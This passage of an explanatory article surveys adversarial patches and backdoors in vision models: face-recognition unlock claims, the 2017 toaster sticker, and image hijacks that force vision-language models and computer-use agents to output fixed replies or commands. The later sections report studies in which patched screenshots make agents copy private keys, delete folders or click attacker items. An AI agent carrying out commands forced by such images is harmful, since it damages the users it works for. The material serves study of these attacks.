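# Image patterns that force a fixed output from a vision model, and the example of a noise pattern that unlocks face recognition

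## How a vision model reaches a decision, and two ways to force it

A vision model takes in an image and returns a decision about it, such as the name of the object in view or whether a face belongs to the owner of a phone. Some image patterns can force the model to return one particular output, whatever else is in view. Researchers have produced such patterns in two ways. An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, computed so that an unmodified model gives a chosen output wherever the region appears. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model itself, and it stays hidden until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. A common example of the danger is a square of what looks like random noise that unlocks a face recognition system for anyone who shows it to the camera. Whether such a pattern exists depends on how these models reach a decision.

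### From pixels to a class score

An image reaches the model as a list of numbers, three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. A colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels is 76,800 numbers. The model, a neural network, passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear step, very often replacing negative results with zero. Near the end, the stack produces a much shorter list of numbers, called the features. If the model is a classifier, meaning that it sorts images into a fixed list of classes, it then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the class scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

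Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph of a cat the scores cat 2.0, dog 1.0 and lamp 0.1. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by their total, which here gives 66%, 24% and 10%. If a small pattern in the corner of the picture adds 4 to the lamp score and leaves the other two unchanged, the lamp's probability rises to 86% and the cat's falls to about 10%, even though the cat is still in full view. To force an output, a pattern only has to push one score above the rest, which is how a printed sticker can make a classifier report a toaster where a banana lies on the table.

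Training sets the model's weights using labelled examples and a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This loss is 0.42 for the cat at 66%, and would be only 0.01 at 99%. The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

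The same calculation works on pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed, so it can guide changes to the picture instead of the model. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the standard form of an adversarial example as x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is a perturbation chosen to make the loss on the true label as large as possible. An attacker who wants one specific wrong answer instead chooses δ to make the loss on that answer as small as possible.

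Doing this directly requires white-box access, which means the attacker can read the model's architecture and weights and so compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can't see these, and has to learn from the model's outputs or prepare the attack on another model and hope it carries over, which it sometimes does. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, found that patches computed on one network also worked on different architectures trained for the same task. Both terms also apply to defenders. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, adds an intermediate grey-box case, such as a defender who has a model's weights but has never seen its training data.

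### From a face to a match

A classifier could in principle recognise faces, with one class for each person. This is closed-set recognition, in which the model chooses among identities it saw in training. It suits a fixed list of celebrities in a laboratory test and hardly anything else, because the maker of a phone or a border gate cannot know in advance who will use it. Deployed systems do open-set recognition, in which the model compares the faces of people it never saw in training. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, observe that most published attacks on face recognition target standard classifiers with a fixed set of identities. Forcing the score for "person 12" in such a classifier works the same way as forcing the score for "lamp". This attack does not work on an open-set system, because it has no separate score for each person.

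A face recognition system is a chain of components. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete systems, uses a typical chain of three neural networks joined by ordinary software. The first network, the detector, scans the whole picture (640 by 640 pixels in this set-up) and returns a box around each face, along with the coordinates of five landmarks such as the eyes. A geometric routine then rotates and scales the face until the eyes sit at fixed positions, 30% and 70% of the way across the crop and about a third of the way down. The second network, the liveness check, is meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph, a screen or a mask, and rejects the attempt if the face looks fake. If the face passes, the third network, the feature extractor, converts the aligned face, at 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers.

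The first time a user goes through this chain, the system stores the embedding. That step is enrolment. At verification it runs the same chain on a new picture and compares the new embedding with the stored one. (A system that identifies people in a crowd compares the new embedding with every entry in its database.)

The comparison makes sense because training pulled the extractor's embeddings of the same person towards a common direction and pushed those of different people apart, and this separation carries over to faces that were not in the training data. Zehavi and colleagues picture the result as narrow cones spreading out from a central point, one per person. A 512-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of cones that are all nearly at right angles to one another.

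Since direction is what counts, many systems measure the angle between two embeddings, usually through its cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths when each list is treated as an arrow. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, an invented user, Anna, has the enrolled embedding (3, 4, 0), simplified to three numbers, with length 5. A new photograph gives (4, 3, 0), also of length 5. The products are 12, 12 and 0, which add up to 24, so the score is 24 / 25 = 0.96. The system accepts her if its threshold is 0.96 or lower. The table adds three more photographs and shows the results for two thresholds.

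| New photograph | Embedding | Cosine with Anna's | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, good light | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | accepted | accepted |
| Anna, dim light and a scarf | (1, 2, 2) | 0.73 | wrongly rejected | accepted |
| Anna's sister | (2, 6, 3) | 0.86 | rejected | wrongly accepted |
| A stranger | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | rejected | rejected |

No threshold gets all four right, because the sister scores higher than Anna in a scarf. Lowering the threshold enough to accept Anna in the scarf also lets her sister in, and raising it enough to keep her sister out falsely rejects Anna. Real systems have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Zehavi and colleagues plotted the angles for a widely used extractor, the threshold separated most pairs but not all, and the overlap grew on a test set whose compilers had deliberately picked different people with similar embeddings.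 Engineers therefore tend to fix a tolerable false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and measure how many false rejections result. Le Roux and colleagues report false rejections at false acceptance rates of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand.

Those rates are measured on people who are not trying to fool the system. It may confuse two strangers once in ten thousand comparisons and still accept nearly everyone who carries the right pattern, because ordinary test photographs never contain the pattern.

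### Finding a pattern, or planting one

The two routes to a fixed output differ in what the attacker holds still. For an adversarial patch, the weights stay as they are and the attacker searches for pixels. The search pastes a candidate patch into many different pictures, measures the loss against the output the attacker wants, averages it, shifts the patch's pixels against the gradient and tries again:

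minimise over p: the average over pictures x of ℓ( f( A(x, p) ), y_target )

Here f is the model, A(x, p) is picture x with patch p pasted in, ℓ is the loss and y_target is the chosen answer. Averaging the loss over many pictures makes the patch general, because it has to work largely regardless of its surroundings. A perturbation fitted to one picture may fail on the next. Doan and colleagues needed only 100 sample images to find patches that misled a classifier across a test collection of 50,000. The weakness arises without anyone putting it there, because the network learns approximate boundaries between classes from a limited set of examples. The search finds places where those boundaries are inaccurate.

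The attacker gives up control over the pattern's appearance, which the gradient determines. A plain pixel search usually produces what looks like garish noise. Doan and colleagues gave the attacker some control by searching only among pictures that an image generator trained on flowers could produce, and they got patches that look like flowers. Even then, the attacker has to accept whichever flower works.

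A backdoor reverses this procedure. The attacker first chooses any pattern, then changes the model so that the pattern produces the desired output. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the training data so that ordinary training teaches the model to respond to the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues describe the alteration as a blend. Inside a chosen area of the picture, each pixel becomes α times the trigger's pixel plus (1 − α) times the original, and outside the area nothing changes. With α = 1 and a small area, the trigger looks like an opaque sticker. With α = 0.3 over the whole face, it is a faint overlay, so where the photograph has brightness 200 and the trigger has 0, the blend has 140. A trigger can therefore be a small patch, a pair of glasses or a change that covers the whole image, and random noise is one of many possible patterns.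 Other attackers edit the model's weights directly, or train the backdoored model themselves and supply it to the victim as a finished product.

(The vocabulary slips a little here. Le Roux and colleagues call data poisoning a black-box attack, because the attacker supplies pictures without controlling the training, and they keep white-box for an attacker who trains the model. In work on patches the same words refer to whether the attacker can read a finished model.)

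A patch attack doesn't change the model, so a defender can't detect it by inspecting the weights, and anyone with a similar model might find another patch. Inspection can help against a backdoor, which changes the weights and perhaps the training data too. To plant one, an attacker needs access to the data or the model before the system goes into use.

### The face-unlock example, taken apart

The usual example is a printed square of noise that unlocks a face recognition system for anyone who holds it up. This example combines several claims that real attacks satisfy separately. Four questions distinguish them: what must the attacker have access to, who can use the pattern, which accounts does it open, and does it still work after passing through the camera and the rest of the system?

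An attacker may need only a copy of the model, or may need access to its training data or weights. An attacker can also interfere with a third target, the database of enrolled faces. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that leaves the model unchanged and adds a single poisoned enrolment, after which other people can get in by wearing a pattern.

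It is easy to confuse who can use the pattern with which accounts it opens, partly because the literature uses the word "universal" for both. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, the trigger becomes a universal key because any attacker can wear it. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses "universal" to mean that the attacker can impersonate any user. Doan and colleagues use the word in a third sense, for a patch that works in any picture. The noise pattern in the story would have to be universal in all three senses.

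An all-to-one attack has the first two. The system accepts anyone who carries the pattern as one particular enrolled person. In the version that Le Roux and colleagues study, an accomplice first enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice's record. This is a serious breach for an office door, where one valid record is enough to get inside, but it doesn't work on a stranger's phone, where no accomplice has enrolled.

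To open the stranger's phone, the attacker needs a master-key attack, which lets them pass as any enrolled user without first enrolling an accomplice. Guo and colleagues built one by interfering with training so that the network reports a match whenever it is shown the attacker's face. Their key opens every account, but it is a particular face rather than a pattern that can be shared.

A master key is probably harder to make because the extractor computes one embedding from each picture, whichever record it will be compared with, and that embedding would have to lie close to everyone's. If the enrolled embeddings are exactly at right angles to one another, the squares of one embedding's cosines with all of them add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.5, each match uses up at least 0.25 of that total, so a single picture can match at most four people. At a threshold of 0.3, it can match at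 most eleven. Real embeddings are only roughly perpendicular, so these figures are only a guide, but they fall far short of a picture that unlocks anyone's phone. The limit doesn't apply to a network that gives the yes-or-no answer itself, as Guo and colleagues' does.

Finally, a pattern may be altered or blocked before it reaches the extractor. In a digital experiment, the researcher writes exact pixel values into the file. In use, the system photographs a printout at an angle, in whatever light there is, then crops, rotates and shrinks the image. *Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoors in face recognition, points out that earlier successes had used identical triggers in training and testing, while the practical danger depends on how the model responds to approximate ones. A noise square that covers the face may also prevent the detector from finding a face, and a liveness check may reject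 a sheet of paper. If a pattern had a 90% chance of passing each of three independent stages, it would pass all three only 73% of the time. Some phones add another obstacle, such as Apple's Face ID, which measures the depth of the face as well as photographing it.

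## The toaster sticker: a patch computed against an unmodified classifier

Most early attacks on image classifiers changed every pixel of one particular picture by a very small amount, under the rule that no pixel may move by more than some limit ε. Such an attack needs the picture itself, as a file the attacker can edit. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on how far a pixel may change and restricted the area instead. Inside the patch the attacker may use any colour, and outside it the picture stays as it was. Their best-known patch is a sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster. The person who computes it doesn't need to know what scene it will lie in, and other people can download the file and print it. (Earlier attackers had fooled face recognition with patterned glasses, but they had to compute each pair for one wearer's face.)

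### The objective and the search

The basic patch search averages the loss over many pictures. Brown and colleagues average over positions, sizes and angles as well:

p̂ = arg max over p of E [ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here ŷ is the target class (toaster), x is a training photograph, l is a position in that photograph, and t is a transformation such as rotation or resizing. The operator A transforms the patch p by t and pastes it into x at l, replacing the pixels underneath. E is the average over random draws of x, l and t, and arg max picks the patch with the highest average. Maximising this average is equivalent to minimising the average loss in the basic search.

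The logarithm affects which patch scores better. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% when upright and 1% when tilted, and another gives it 40% either way. The first has the higher average probability, 50% against 40%, but the second has the higher average log-probability, −0.92 against −2.31, so it scores better. A near-total failure lowers the average log-probability more than a strong success elsewhere can raise it. And when 1,000 classes share the total probability, 40% will often still be enough to make "toaster" the top class.

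The search itself is a loop:

1. The program draws a batch of ordinary photographs and, for each, a random position, size and angle.
2. It turns and scales the current patch to match, and pastes it in.
3. The classifier returns a probability of "toaster" for every patched picture.
4. The program computes the gradient of the average log-probability for the patch's pixels, working back through the network and then through the pasting step. It can do so because every pixel of a turned or shrunken patch is a weighted average of pixels in the original patch.
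5. The program shifts each patch pixel slightly in the direction that raises the average, keeps the colours within the valid range, and starts again with fresh photographs and fresh positions.

The attacker does all the computing beforehand and has no link to the model by the time the sticker is on a table.

An attacker can also constrain every pixel of the patch to stay within ε of a starting picture. Brown and colleagues used a related method to disguise the patch as a tie-dye peace sign, and the disguised patch kept much of its effect.

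### Why the patch survives printing and photography

Averaging over positions, sizes and angles is called expectation over transformation. Brown and colleagues took it from earlier work on 3D-printed objects. In a photograph, a sticker on a table looks roughly like the digital patch moved, rotated and resized. The attacker can't know in advance what position, angle and size the sticker will have in the photograph, but if the search has covered a wide enough range, the real combination probably lies inside it.

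The averaging also changes the kind of pattern produced. If part of a patch only works when its pixels line up exactly with the pixels of the picture, it helps in one random draw and does nothing, or harm, in the next, so the gradients from different draws largely cancel. The averaging reinforces shapes and colours that raise the toaster score in most draws. Very fine detail can also be lost when the picture shrinks. A chequerboard of single black and white pixels turns an even grey at half its width, because each new pixel is the average of two black and two white ones. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mixing of colours when a camera moves away from a printed patch, and addresses it by grouping the patch's pixels into larger blocks of one colour.

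Brown and colleagues varied only position, size and rotation, and their printable sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright. According to Bagley and colleagues, later searches usually vary brightness and contrast too and add random noise. Many also use a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce well, and total variation, which penalises patterns that are not smooth by adding up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels.

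Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested which of these ingredients matter. They built three-dimensional computer models of real scenes from photographs, attached a patch to an object in each, and rendered each scene from more than 2,400 views. A patch computed without any expectation over transformation rarely worked except near the view it was computed for. Adding only blur, noise and compression barely helped. Adding changes of perspective, angle, position and size produced most of the gain, and the two penalties made little difference to where the patch worked. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, likewise found that simulating weather during the search didn't necessarily produce a better patch. Brown and colleagues seem to have picked the right variations in 2017, although they left out perspective.

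### How a small region outweighs the rest of the scene

Brown and colleagues suggest, without testing it separately, that the attack exploits how classification tasks are set up. A photograph of a kitchen may show a banana, a knife and a plate, but the training data gives it a single correct label. The network must therefore learn to pick out the most salient item, and a computed patch can be far more salient to the network than any real object.

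A small patch can outweigh a larger object because of how a network combines features. ResNet-50, one of the classifiers attacked, averages its features near the end over a 7 by 7 grid of positions in the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banana covers 20 of the 49 positions and produces a banana feature of strength 5 at each, while a patch covers 4 positions and produces a toaster feature of strength 50 at each. The banana feature then averages 2.0 and the toaster feature 4.1, even though the patch doesn't cover the banana. If ordinary photographs never produce a feature of strength 50, training never corrects the network's response to one.

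This explanation implies that a toaster patch should do less damage to a model that labels each object or each pixel separately. Brown and colleagues expected such a model to report a toaster at the patch without changing its output for the rest of the picture. Later evidence supports them in part. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, in models that label every pixel of a street scene, patches against convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, mostly changed the labels close to the patch. Woo and Lee, however, lowered a detector's confidence in a car by laying patterned strips around it, without touching the car. They had computed the strips to hide cars, so this doesn't contradict the prediction about toasters, but it shows that a patch can affect the output for something beside it.

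### What the 2017 experiments found

Brown and colleagues attacked Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19, five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one white-box test, they computed a single patch against all five networks and averaged its success across them. In another, they computed and tested a patch on one network only. For the black-box test, they computed a patch against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into the images. They tested each patch at each size on 400 random images, at random positions.

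"Adversarial Patch" plots success rate against patch size, and the method works poorly when the patch is small. An attacker who has the model, knows the picture and will accept any wrong answer can sometimes succeed by changing one pixel in a 32 by 32 picture, or 0.1% of the area. A patch must be much larger if it has to produce one chosen answer in any picture, at any position, on a network that wasn't used to compute it. Still, the computed patches did far better than a picture of a toaster at the same sizes, which rules out the explanation that the classifier reports a toaster simply because the picture now contains one.

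The researchers printed the patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, it labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. This is a white-box result because VGG16 was among the networks used to compute the patch. The test used only one table, so it doesn't give a success rate. The sticker also had some effect on a third-party recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers think this may be partly because they hadn't adjusted the colours for printing.

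As in the face-unlock example, the attacker doesn't modify the victim's model, and anyone can use the pattern. But the sticker works by raising a class score, which a phone's face recognition doesn't have. A patch that opened the phone would have to move the attacker's embedding close to the owner's.

### Size and position

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured how much a patch's effect depends on its position, which the 2017 curves average over. They pasted ten existing patches into ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels on a fine grid of positions, which meant running ResNet-50 about 110 million times. They counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen label. For a patch computed to be classified as a plate, at least one position produced an error in 84% of pictures when the patch measured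 50 by 50 pixels (5% of the area), and in 69% when it measured 10 by 10 pixels (about 0.2%). These figures reflect the best of thousands of positions per picture, so an attacker who has to choose one in advance will do worse.

The plate patch succeeded more often when it was placed on the main object. At 50 by 50 pixels on ResNet-50, it succeeded in 39% of pictures at a random position and in 46% when Kimhi and colleagues used a separate segmentation model to find the main object and put the patch on top of it. At 25 by 25 pixels, the figures were 19% and 21%. Some of these errors may come from the patch hiding the object. A ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations did only a little better, with the larger patch succeeding in 36% of pictures at a random position and 39% on the main object. This supports a warning by Brown and colleagues that defences against small changes may not stop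 large local ones.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen label, and they found much larger effects of position. They generated the patch with a neural network and compared three placements: random, central, and at the peak of a heat map. A separate ResNet-50 produced the heat map, which marks the areas that contribute most to the target class. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that received the chosen label, for patches covering 2% and 8% of the picture.

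| Classifier | Patch (pixels) | Random position | Centre | Peak of heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32 × 32 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 64 × 64 | 8.7% | 50.5% | 99.98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 32 × 32 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 × 64 | 87.9% | 79.9% | 99.99% |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 × 32 | 22.3% | 98.0% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 64 × 64 | 27.6% | 83.9% | 99.9% |

Heat-map placement does better than random placement in every row except the fifth, where it does much worse. Random placement probably gives poor results because the published training procedure always puts the patch at the peak of the heat map, without the averaging over positions that Brown and colleagues built in, so the patch works less well elsewhere. An attacker with a printed sticker has little control over where it will appear in somebody else's photograph, so the figures near 100% apply to a digital attacker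 who can edit the picture. Kazoom and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the search uses the victim model's probability for the target class, so the attacker needs access to at least that.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

The five networks of 2017 were all convolutional. Many newer models, including the two ViT models in the table, are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the squares in every layer, however far apart they are. Saying that patches "transfer" to transformers can mean either that the same method of computing a patch works on them or that a patch computed on one model works unchanged on another.

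The method also works on transformers. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, took a technique designed for convolutional person detectors, which simulates creases in clothing while the patch is being computed, and applied it to four transformers that decide whether a picture shows a person. They computed a new patch for each model. With its patch added, each model labelled between 40.04% and 99.97% of the pictures of people "not a person". Two of the models had the same architecture but different earlier training. The rate was 40.04% for the one first trained on the larger image collection and 66.40% for the other, which suggests that broader training helps a model resist the attack. The test was easy for the attacker, though, because the models had only two answers to choose from and the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, enough to hide part of the person.

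A finished patch transfers much less well to other models. In the street-scene study, a patch computed against one segmentation model lowered that model's score from 0.8996 to 0.7914 but had almost no effect on the others, whether convolutional or transformer. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that estimate distance from a single picture. Patches computed against one convolutional model succeeded 84.8% of the time on that model, 18.5% on another convolutional model, and never on two transformers. Patches computed against one of the transformers succeeded 65.3% of the time on that transformer and at most 1.5% on the two convolutional models.

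These results look worse than the transfer reported by Brown and colleagues, or by Doan and colleagues for their flower patches. Part of the gap may arise because Brown and colleagues trained their black-box patch on four networks at once, which favours patterns that several networks share, and all four were convolutional, like the fifth network they tested it on. The distance study also used an unusually strict count, in which each patch had to cause two different errors on demand and no error the rest of the time.

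### A patch that can be switched on

That strict count follows from what Jiang and colleagues wanted to build. An ordinary patch affects every model that meets it, which makes it easy to notice. Theirs is a printed pattern that stays the same but only takes effect under a condition the attacker controls, such as coloured light falling on it or a traffic cone standing next to it. For coloured light, the search adds up several losses:

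minimise over δ: ℓ( f(x + δ), y ) + Σₖ ℓ( f(x + δ + cₖ), yₖ )

The first term keeps the correct answer y when the pattern δ is on the object in normal light. Each further term requires a different answer yₖ under condition cₖ, such as green light. One pattern has to satisfy all the terms, so each added condition leaves fewer patterns that work.

Jiang and colleagues call the light or the cone a trigger, but this is an adversarial patch rather than a backdoor because nobody has altered the model.

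In simulation, the full set of behaviours worked in 71.9% to 85.9% of cases on three traffic-sign detectors, and in 62.3% to 95.9% on five sign classifiers. The researchers then printed the patch, fixed it to a stop sign and filmed it on a closed road with a camera on a small unmanned vehicle. Success on the three detectors fell to between 36.7% and 48.7%. The detector was supposed to miss the sign under one colour of light, which worked in 96.1% to 98.9% of cases, and to report a traffic light under the other, which worked in 58.8% to 69.2%. In this test, suppressing an answer was much easier than forcing a particular one, which is what opening a stranger's phone requires.

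The cone was less effective farther from the sign. One detector failed to detect the sign in 95.5% of cases when the cone stood within 5 centimetres of it, and in 51.5% at 15 to 20 centimetres. Coloured light also works less well in bright daylight.

### How much is lost in real scenes

Other comparisons of digital and printed patches show similar losses. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large. Printing changed the colour of 99.34% of the pixels, and the values the camera recorded kept shifting even under controlled conditions.

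The best design can also differ between digital tests and the real world. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better because it stayed visible more consistently from above.

Yuan and Zhang give the most detailed account of where a printed patch stops working. They chose seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and computed a patch for each that would make a vision transformer return a chosen label, using expectation over transformation and full access to the model. Then they attached the printed patches to the objects and took about 300 photographs per scene from different distances and angles. They also ran the usual digital test on the same viewpoints, in which a program warps the patch to fit the view and pastes it into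 a picture of the scene without the patch.

| Distance | Angle from the front | Success, printed patch | Success, pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% |
| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% |
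| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% |
| over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% |
| all views | all angles | 45.26% | 51.72% |

The two totals are fairly close, but only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. At close range and a steep angle, the pasted patch succeeded in about 60% of cases and the printed one almost never. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the pasting, which can keep the patch looking as it does from the front when a real one would look very narrow. Angle alone doesn't explain the printed patch's failures, since it did best at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres. The success curves of Brown and colleagues and the placement results of 2025 also come from pasted patches, so they are weak evidence about a sticker seen from the side.

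In Yuan and Zhang's rendered scenes, larger patches succeeded more often, but patches of every size lost much of their effect at steep angles and outside a favourable range of distances. Rotating the camera about its line of sight reduced their success only slightly, because the patch kept its shape in the picture.

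## Images that make a vision-language model give a fixed reply

The toaster patch works by raising the score of one class. A vision-language model takes a picture with a question or instruction and answers in text, so it has no fixed list of image classes. An attacker can still force the output, because the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and choosing each token is a classification with the model's whole vocabulary as the classes.

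### From one label to a sequence of words

In a typical design, a vision encoder turns the picture into features, a small projection network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in such models, gives the standard formula for the probability of a complete reply. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the picture, the question and the tokens before it. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which serves as the loss:

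ℓ = − Σₜ log P( yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, q )

Here x is the picture, q is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply the attacker wants. At each position, the program gives the model the target reply up to that point and records the probability of the next target token. The gradient of the sum then shows how to change the pixels, as in the toaster example.

A long reply is harder to force than a single label. If each of 33 tokens has a probability of 99%, a model with its temperature setting at 1 picks tokens at random according to their probabilities and produces the whole reply 72% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it produces the whole reply every time.

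In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used this loss to find pictures that make LLaVA-13B, an open model, answer any request with the same advertisement for a malicious download. They varied the request, whereas the toaster search varied the scene, and summed the loss over about 52,000 written instructions. They then tested the pictures on 1,000 instructions not used in the search and counted only exact matches as successes.

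When each pixel could change by at most 4/255 of its range, the picture succeeded on 94% of the new instructions. At half that limit, it never succeeded. A patch in a fixed position succeeded 95% of the time at 60 by 60 pixels, or 7% of the picture, and never at 40 by 40. A patch that could appear anywhere still failed at 120 by 120 pixels, but succeeded 98% of the time at 160 by 160, about half the picture. Success rates probably jumped so abruptly because the reply had to match exactly, so one wrong token counted as a failure. The pictures still did better than a leading automated text attack of the time, which added meaningless tokens to the request and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

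Bailey and colleagues had access to the model's weights. More recent work with the same aim often assumes this access too. For example, *Attention Hijacking* (2026) looks for one image that makes the model give the same reply to many different questions.

### When the reply is a command

An agent is a program that lets a model act. It takes a screenshot, sends it to the model with the user's request, extracts a command from the reply, executes it and takes another screenshot. A person could ignore a strange reply, but usually nobody reads it before the agent executes the command. If a picture on the screen forces a fixed reply, it also determines the command, and the attacker needs no access to the user's computer.

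In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows computer by running code from the model's reply. One target reply was a 33-token program that exhausts the computer's memory. Another, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website. They altered about a seventh of the screen, either part of the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. Most tests used the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, whose weights are public.

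A patch computed for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. At temperature 0 it also worked on 57% to 100% of new requests, depending on the setting and the target, but it never worked on a new screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then computed patches using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 steps for the wallpaper instead of 600. These patches worked on all unseen combinations at temperature 0 and on 75% to 90% at temperature 1. The icons or neighbouring posts changed between screenshots but the patch stayed in the same place on the screen, so the patches are universal only in a limited sense.

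Other attacks differ in how much control over the screen they assume. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) changes pixels across a whole web page, which requires access to the page's source code. *MIRAGE* (2026) changes only a region that an outsider could legitimately fill. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) demonstrates an attack that altered only one picture among a home page's recommendations. The agent, built on the open model UI-TARS-7B, was meant to open the first playlist but went straight to a promotional site.

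### Between the words and the effect

Even when an image forces a model to give the attacker's chosen reply, the intended action may not follow. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks failed between the reply and the action, using 700-by-500-pixel patches on web pages they controlled. The user's request was harmless, such as writing a short log file, but the patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal and enter a damaging command, such as one that copies a private key or deletes a folder. The researchers ran 120 cases on each of five open models.

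| Model | Exact target text | Command accepted by the agent | Intended change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the target text in every case but never caused the damage, because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Elsewhere, some of the loss occurs before the agent interprets the reply, because the browser crops and compresses the patch before it reaches the screenshot. The attack also depended heavily on position. In a separate test, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original coordinates, but in none of 96 attempts at eight surrounding positions. Liu and colleagues computed the patches over several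 screenshots and requests, but separately for each model, so the table doesn't show whether a patch works on a model it wasn't computed for.

In one of the successful runs, the agent copied the file and then went back to installing the software the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the copying.

A fixed string is a poor target when the correct command changes from page to page. Many web agents number the items on a page and have the model reply with a number, so the attacker's product may be item 3 today and item 7 tomorrow. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt the page at every step of the search. Each time, they put the attacker's picture in a different place among different competitors and set the target to its number on that page.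 They also excluded from the loss every token that the agent discards, which shortened the target by 87.4% on average.

Changing one product or profile picture by at most 16/255 per pixel made the agent click on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases, averaged over four agent set-ups that used six open models between them. The user requests were new, but the search had already used the page layouts. In one set-up, Han and colleagues followed the agent to the end of the task, and it completed the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9% of cases. The best earlier attack, taken from *Environmental Injection Attacks*, reached 17.4% on the same tasks. That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the older attack had to target one fixed number while the numbering changed.

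### What carries over to models the attacker can't read

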